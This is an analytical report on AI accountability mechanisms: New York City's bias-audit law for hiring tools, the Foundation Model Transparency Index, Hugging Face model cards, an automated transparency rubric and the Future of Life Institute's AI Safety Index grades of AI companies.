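Companies can avoid a voluntary audit if they expect a bad result. New York City tried to remove that choice for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the results are public. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

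### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. The law covers tools that only screen applicants at an early stage, but not tools that search a database for people to invite to apply.

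The software must also "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-screening software. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The other weights the software's score at 40% and a recruiter's opinion at 60%. Only the first employer needs an audit, even though the software may be just as biased when the second uses it.

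The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. DCWP doesn't approve or license auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them, and how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

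The law doesn't require employers to act on bad audit results. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP doesn't enforce them and passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Calculating an impact ratio

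Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. An invented example with 400 applicants shows why the combinations matter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
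| White women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black men | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black women | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

The software selects 40% of all women and 46% of all men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.87. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.87. But the ratio for Black women is only 38 / 50 = 0.76, which neither broader comparison shows.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, US employment regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. This employer would pass the four-fifths rule for women and for Black applicants, but not for Black women.

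The rule is only a rough guide. Regulators may look more closely at a ratio below 0.8, but the employer may still be able to justify its method. Employers can also be sued when the ratio is above 0.8. Federal support for this approach may be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo from June 2026 argues that enforcement based on adverse impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

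Ratios from small groups are unreliable. If software selects five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8, and rejecting one more woman would lower it to 0.6. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless figures but also means that an audit may include no ratio for Native American applicants. A tool can also have high ratios and be useless to the employer. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough pool.

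Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.33, which the employer doesn't have to publish.

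### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits on employers' websites as if they were applying for jobs. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

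Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that had openings in the city at the time, the researchers found 14 reports and 12 notices. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants.

These numbers don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use hiring software at all, might use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted the audit somewhere they didn't look. The employer could also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or is keeping its audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

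The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers the law covered, which nobody outside the companies knows. If only the 14 employers with reports were covered, every covered employer with openings in the city had complied. If 140 were covered, 10% had, and if all 267 were covered, about 5% had. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but nobody had checked.

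The published audits had suspiciously good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports (18 including duplicates) were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, possibly most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500), while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help the person suing. Wright and colleagues found that, before their study began, one employer had taken down an audit showing low ratios for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the software.

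### What auditors encountered

*Auditing Work*, the companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), is based on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits during the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it was effective.

The calculations were easy once auditors had the data, which was often hard to get. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often control the data. Some vendors were reluctant to share it, and confidentiality agreements were also an obstacle. One auditor had to press vendors aggressively to get enough data for a proper audit. The auditor also warned that the city had given so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could easily pick applicants whose results made the software look good.

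Employers also lacked information on applicants' race and sex. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees reported that some auditors still inferred them from people's names. One employer without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are, but applicants can learn almost nothing from an impact ratio based on that assumption.

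Auditors disagreed about what independence required. Some sold their clients advice on reducing bias, which could help the client but might also make the auditor reluctant to report that the advice had failed. Others thought an auditor should only assess the tool. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, although DCWP's guide rules out anyone who works for the employer.

The interviews also provide the best evidence that the audits affected how companies think. One auditor said clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. The same auditor thought the law had led clients to think about responsible AI and keep better records of their systems. These are changes in what companies notice, but the evidence comes from people who sell audits. Only 16 of the 42 people Groves and colleagues invited took part, and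 the law was less than six months old at the time.

### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared in the collection.

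Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low, but the two studies count different things. An audit that uses all of the federal categories has two ratios for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations, or 23 in total. If each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 and they are independent, the chance that an audit has at least one low ratio is:

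1 − 0.977²³ = 0.41, or 41%

This doesn't fully reconcile the two results, because real ratios aren't independent and the later study covers more audits. But it does show that "almost every ratio passes" and "half the audits contain a failure" can both be fair descriptions of similar data, and an employer will prefer the first description.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, software selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of these ratios probably reflect small numbers of applicants.

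The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose an audit covers 400 men, of whom the software selected 200, and 400 women, of whom it selected 180. The impact ratio for women is 45% / 50% = 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women, the possible range is:

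- **Software selected none of them:** 180 / 600 = 30%, so the ratio is 0.60.
- **Software selected all of them:** 380 / 600 = 63%, so the ratio is 1.27.

A published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with serious discrimination against women, or with an advantage for them. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios, or for 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. Both percentages are worst-case figures rather than estimates of how many tools are biased, because they are calculated as if the software rejected every unknown applicant in the group in question.

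The data could also have little to do with the employer. The city allows several employers that use the same tool to pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results for HireVue tools. An applicant to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how the software treats JetBlue's applicants.

In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants. The city permits this when there are too few real records, but it sets no standards for the test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, which would give ratios close to 1 whatever the tool did. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

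Auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. BABL AI, whose staff argue that an audit should end in a definite result, declared that a tool had passed its standards even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed on any point. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

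Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, so the researchers weren't neutral about the law's purpose. However, they published their data and code, so others can check the results. Their collection leaves out audits that employers kept private, so the true situation could be worse than what they found.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

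In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One company could account for several of these violations.

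According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 names came from lists the ACLU and Cornell had compiled of companies with published audits. These should be among the city's most law-abiding employers, since they had commissioned and posted an audit. The comparison shows that DCWP checked published audits poorly, but it doesn't cover employers that had published none. Timko and Schmidt's post appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue ones with identical results, so the firm benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

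DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. A staff member told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. When DCWP reviewed the companies, it didn't use its official investigation workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

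Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers repeat their audits every year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of the software. It declined to look for violations before receiving a complaint, to find out why so few people complained, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCWP argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is technically correct, but DCWP is unlikely to find such evidence if it doesn't look for violations.

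DCWP has since become a more forceful regulator in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a more aggressive approach. As part of this work, DCWP helped job seekers in early 2026 by sending warning letters about illegal fees, including those that employment agencies charge them, but the letters did not concern biased software.

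New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It doesn't change what private employers must do under Local Law 144. The study could still be useful, because the city can examine its own hiring records without persuading a company to share them.

### Did anyone change a tool?

None of the three academic studies documents a case in which an employer or vendor altered a tool because of an audit. The closest case is an employer that told Wright and colleagues it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring for New York jobs to comply with the law. That decision affected applicants for those jobs but left the software unchanged for everyone outside the city. New York applicants may or may not be better off, since the people who now read their CVs could be more biased than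 the software.

Some vendors may have improved their tools without telling anyone, but the published audits are a poor way to find out. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they couldn't have detected a change. Employers also often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, leaving the earlier results unavailable to anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

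Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret. If a tool's lowest ratio rises from 0.75 in 2023 to 0.85 in 2024, the vendor may have retrained the model, another employer with different applicants may have joined the pool, or the auditor may have chosen different records. The reports often omit the software's version number, so readers can't tell whether the vendor changed anything. A convincing study would run the old and new versions on the same applications and ask the vendor why it made the change.

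Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. AstraZeneca's managers did something similar when they had an audit coming up. But AstraZeneca chose to be audited, while an employer in New York can often conclude that the law doesn't apply and never consider those questions.

### Bad drafting, bad enforcement or the wrong remedy

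Some critics blame the drafting, particularly the words "substantially assist". DCWP published two drafts of its rules and held two public hearings before adopting the final version in April 2023, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments from the last round. Software vendors generally argued that the rules were too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups, including some of the study's own authors, warned that employers would use "substantially assist" to exempt themselves, but the phrase stayed in the final version.

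Consumer Reports' *New Research* makes the same objection, that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that turns information about applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Some employers who barely look at the scores would then have to pay for audits of little value. But an inspector can much more easily check whether software produces a score than how heavily a recruiter relied on it.

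The case against DCWP's enforcement is also strong, and the city could have avoided some of these failures under the existing law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. DCWP's response supports the Comptroller, because the department attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources. If DCWP has this power, it could start by asking large employers what hiring software they use and why they consider it exempt.

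But better enforcement would mostly produce more audits. An employer could hire a good auditor, publish an impact ratio of 0.5, and still meet every requirement. Other critics therefore think publishing ratios is the wrong remedy. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid biased employers, and employers to demand better software to protect their reputations. Yet trained students often failed to find the notices or audits, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. An applicant who finds one may need the job anyway. The employer doesn't have to offer a human reviewer unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability, and nobody publishes impact ratios for human reviewers.

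Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, which would give the audits consequences, although any threshold would be arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.8, the employer in the example above would have to raise its ratio of 0.76 for Black women. It could improve the software, or it could select 47 white men instead of 50, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 without helping any Black women. A minimum would also give employers with low ratios another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them.

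Protecting employers from lawsuits over the results they publish would make it less risky for them to report honestly, but it could take evidence away from applicants whom the software harmed. A reasonable compromise might be to protect employers only while they fix the problem.

The drafting probably explains most of the missing audits, because an employer that considers itself exempt has no reason to commission one. The idea behind the law has barely had a fair test, since applicants and journalists can't pressure employers whose results they never see. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all the audits on one public website. If the website preserved version numbers and old reports, researchers could find out whether anyone had fixed a biased tool, though registration wouldn't force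 anyone to do so.

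## Transparency scores for AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a longer record than New York's audits, which are hard to compare over time. It scores companies on how much they tell the public about their foundation models, which are large AI models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many purposes. A team led from Stanford University has published three editions since 2023. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the team's leaders, hoped companies would be motivated to disclose more by seeing how they compared with competitors.

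### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 100 indicators worth one point each, with no partial credit. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release.

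Three examples show what earns a point:

- **Compute provider:** The company must name whoever supplied the computers that trained the model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but nobody in 2025. Nine of the 13 companies earned this point in 2025.
- **Training hardware:** The company must give both the type and the number of chips. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100s. For its 2025 model it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number, which wasn't enough.
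- **Risk evaluation:** The company must test the model's risks before release and publish the results when it releases the model. Only four companies did. IBM reported 0.85 on a discrimination test where higher is better, but 0.2 would have earned the same point.

In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, answering every indicator for a flagship model they had chosen in consultation with the team. The team wrote reports for six others from public documents, using an AI agent to search for anything the researchers had missed. Two researchers scored each answer separately, then settled their disagreements.

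Companies could contest the scores by email or in meetings before publication. On average, they clarified or corrected 19 answers, and their scores rose by about 10 points. A company that puts effort into this stage can therefore raise its score substantially, even if its products and public documents are no better than a rival's.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. If each awarded about 31% of the points, roughly the average before companies responded, they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.75, far higher than in the Farsight experiment. Scorers can agree more easily on whether a company named its supplier than on how serious a harm is.

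### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 12 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 33 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 14 | 41 | 95 |

The team announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Most of the fall in the average, however, came from a change in which companies the team scored. Using the published scores, the drop of 17.2 points breaks down as follows:

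| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Without the five that the team didn't score in 2025 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The remaining nine, with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| With the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About two-thirds of the decline was therefore not caused by any company becoming more secretive. The other third comes from nine companies whose scores moved in very different directions.

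| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |

Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret because the team rewrote the test. In 2025 it kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55. Many indicators also became stricter. For example, the one on capabilities used to accept any clear description of several things the model could do, but now requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

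Who wrote the report also affects the score. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven companies fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. Across all 13 companies in 2025, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25. Part of this gap probably reflects a real difference in transparency. On six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the company has released the model's code, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. This much smaller gap suggests that the overall scores partly measure companies' willingness to write a report.

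The models also changed. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship, but Mistral kept its 2025 flagship on its own servers. Mistral therefore lost the point for openly releasing its model. It also lost all 15 points it had earned for describing how it built its model.

Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data, its energy use and its carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI notes that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised the matter. Stricter indicators can't explain these cases or IBM's 31-point gain, so there is no sign of a uniform trend across the industry.

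The six companies that were scored in every edition averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. By these figures, they kept less than half of their 2024 gain, but the 2025 test was harder, so their transparency probably fell less than their scores did.

### Information that companies had never published

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that the index affects what companies do. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) used the same 100 indicators as in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that wasn't yet public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points.

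The cause is clearer here than in most before-and-after comparisons, because the companies disclosed the information in reports they wrote for the index or in documents they updated during the process. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It might have published this eventually, but it almost certainly did so in early 2024 because it was asked to.

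Some of the new information was less impressive. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Several companies gained points on the treatment of data workers by stating that they used none from outside. The team also admits that it marked generously, usually rounding up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point.

It is also unclear whether companies disclosed more because they were ranked or because they were asked. The six companies new to the index in 2024 averaged 57.5 points, only about one point less than the eight that the team had ranked before. If public ranking were the main cause, the companies with a previous score to improve should have been further ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because the newcomers could read the 2023 indicators in advance. But it fits the simpler explanation that companies disclosed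 more because the team sent them 100 specific questions and discussed the answers with them for weeks.

Transparency scoring only works if companies agree to answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft took part in 2024 and declined in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Companies that took part also withheld a lot of information. Google acknowledged that it didn't publish the information for 30 of the indicators, in some cases arguing that doing so could help competitors copy its methods.

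Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed the most. The four in the 2025 edition averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model may be liable if it goes wrong, so it has more reason than most chatbot users to ask about training data. IBM may also have had less to lose by being open. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, a tiny sum by the leading companies' standards. Wan and colleagues found that developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

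### From disclosure to development

None of this shows that a company built a model differently. The team scored AI21 Labs on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both 2023 and 2024. Its score rose from 25 to 75 because the company disclosed more about a model it had already finished.

The index could still influence the next model, because a company has to measure emissions or risks before it can report them, and the results may lead someone to act. Some indicators also directly reward practices, such as testing for risks before release or paying outsiders who find flaws. However, companies mostly earned the easier points. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks and eight demonstrated some of them, but only five had evaluated the risk of unintentional harm, such as bias, and four the risk of deliberate misuse. If the index were prompting a lot of new safety work, more companies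 should have earned the points that require it.

Disclosure can also create legal risk, regardless of the model's quality. Anthropic settled a copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion in 2025. A developer that publishes a list of its data gains a few points but may help someone sue, so secrecy is a reasonable commercial choice even for a company that wants a good score. The risk of a lawsuit could push a developer to use properly licensed data, which would change how it builds models, but it could just as easily lead the developer to disclose nothing. In 2025, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data.

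Asking the people who build the models would be a better way to settle the question. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kogen of another index, Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Researchers could interview people at AI developers in the same way, and ask them to name a specific training or testing decision that somebody changed because the company had missed a point.

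The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026, and developers have since replaced the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Training data seems to have stayed largely secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that developers had released openly and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. The next edition will be harder to interpret, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and has allowed penalties since August 2026. The team matched some of its indicators to the official template for that summary, so a rise in those scores would probably be due more to the law than to the ranking.

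### Model cards on Hugging Face

The index covers a few well-known companies that expect people to check their documents, but most developers have no such audience. Many share models on the website Hugging Face, where they can attach a model card, a short document describing what the model does, how they trained it and where it fails.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. It found that 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers wrote much more about what they had built than about how well it worked.

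| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

When developers did report test results, they tended to give one figure for everyone. In *Gender Shades*, overall figures like these had obscured face-analysis products' errors on darker-skinned women. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact appeared to come from software that trains a model and automatically writes part of its model card. Automation is an easy way to increase disclosure, but developers can't act on emissions figures they never read.

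Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how often a model is downloaded. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that kept their poor documentation.

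Downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 11% to 48%, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the first batch of 26 rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing, since the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models' downloads were counted over the same holiday. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, which a few models that happened to become popular could explain.

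If the effect is real, it gives developers a commercial reason to write fuller cards but no particular reason to improve their models, because in this experiment someone other than the developers wrote the cards and the models were unchanged. The researchers measured only downloads, so they couldn't tell whether people who read about a model's limitations used it more carefully or chose a different one.

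### A rubric scored by language models

Stanford's index took a team a year to produce. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3. Its software searches the web for each item on a rubric, and three language models classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. The rubric gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use.

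The largest gaps were in the safety items. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of 200 points for documenting deceptive behaviour and 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The researchers also read 100 Hugging Face model cards and documents from five leading companies, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A buyer comparing two models may struggle to find the same information about both.

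xAI, the maker of Grok, scores very differently in the Atlas and the Stanford index. Mamirov and colleagues place it among the most transparent developers in the Atlas, at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index, tied for last. Different weights explain some of the gap, because xAI earned almost nothing for describing its data and computing power, which count for much more in the Stanford index. But it also earned no points there for documenting risks, which carries the most weight in the Atlas. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, before Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, so xAI may have started to publish more.

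The automated scoring may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies. On an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant information that the human researchers had missed, and on eight it missed information they had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which took an expert to recognize. If the Atlas's language models make the same mistake, a company could raise its score by publishing many pages that mention every risk but say little about any of them.

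## Grading AI companies' safety practices and promises

Stanford's index gives AI developers points for disclosing information, even when it is unflattering. Other rubrics are meant to grade how safely a company behaves or how good its safety promises are. This is harder, partly because the most important promises concern models that don't exist yet.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

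The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how they manage the risks of their most capable models. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside experts test the model before release | C+ |
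| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's written policy sets thresholds for action | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Staff can report safety concerns without retaliation | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | The company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ |

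The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence for the domains they know best and give each company one letter grade in each. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

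The individual indicators have no scores. In Stanford's index each one is worth a point, but here the reviewers decide how much each one matters. Even if a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, some would count more than others overall, because some domains have fewer indicators. One of the four indicators on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten on information sharing.

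If each company were graded on its worst domain instead of its average across domains, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

### The grades since December 2024

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covered six companies, according to *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024). The United Nations University reported that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. The table shows the three editions since, with July 2025 scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

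| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
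| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The average score of the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026 barely changed, rising from 1.40 to 1.47. Six companies' scores rose slightly, and xAI's fell sharply.

Some of the movement is probably noise. The institute appears to round its letters down, since Anthropic's 2.66 received a C+ (2.3) although it is closer to a B- (2.7). If it did the same in December 2025, DeepSeek's D then meant a score of at least 1.0, and DeepSeek would have more than doubled its score in five months and lost more than half of it in the next seven. A company could change that much, but the swing is about as large as the whole gap between fifth place and last in July 2026, so the order of the bottom five companies means little.

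OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean even less, because the company missed a C+ by 0.02 points. One reviewer could have changed the result by grading it one full letter higher in one domain. The full report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked above the four that didn't. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers. Stanford's index had a similar gap between companies that wrote their own reports and companies that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to fill in a safety survey. Reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of people, including minors. But a company that doesn't answer gives reviewers less to credit, and the institute acknowledges that it often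 can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

### Weaker pledges to pause

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding attracted the most attention in July 2026.

The pledges were in the companies' safety frameworks, which are written policies for handling catastrophic risks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases a model with those abilities. According to the reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Google DeepMind in effect voided the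 pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta also backtracked.

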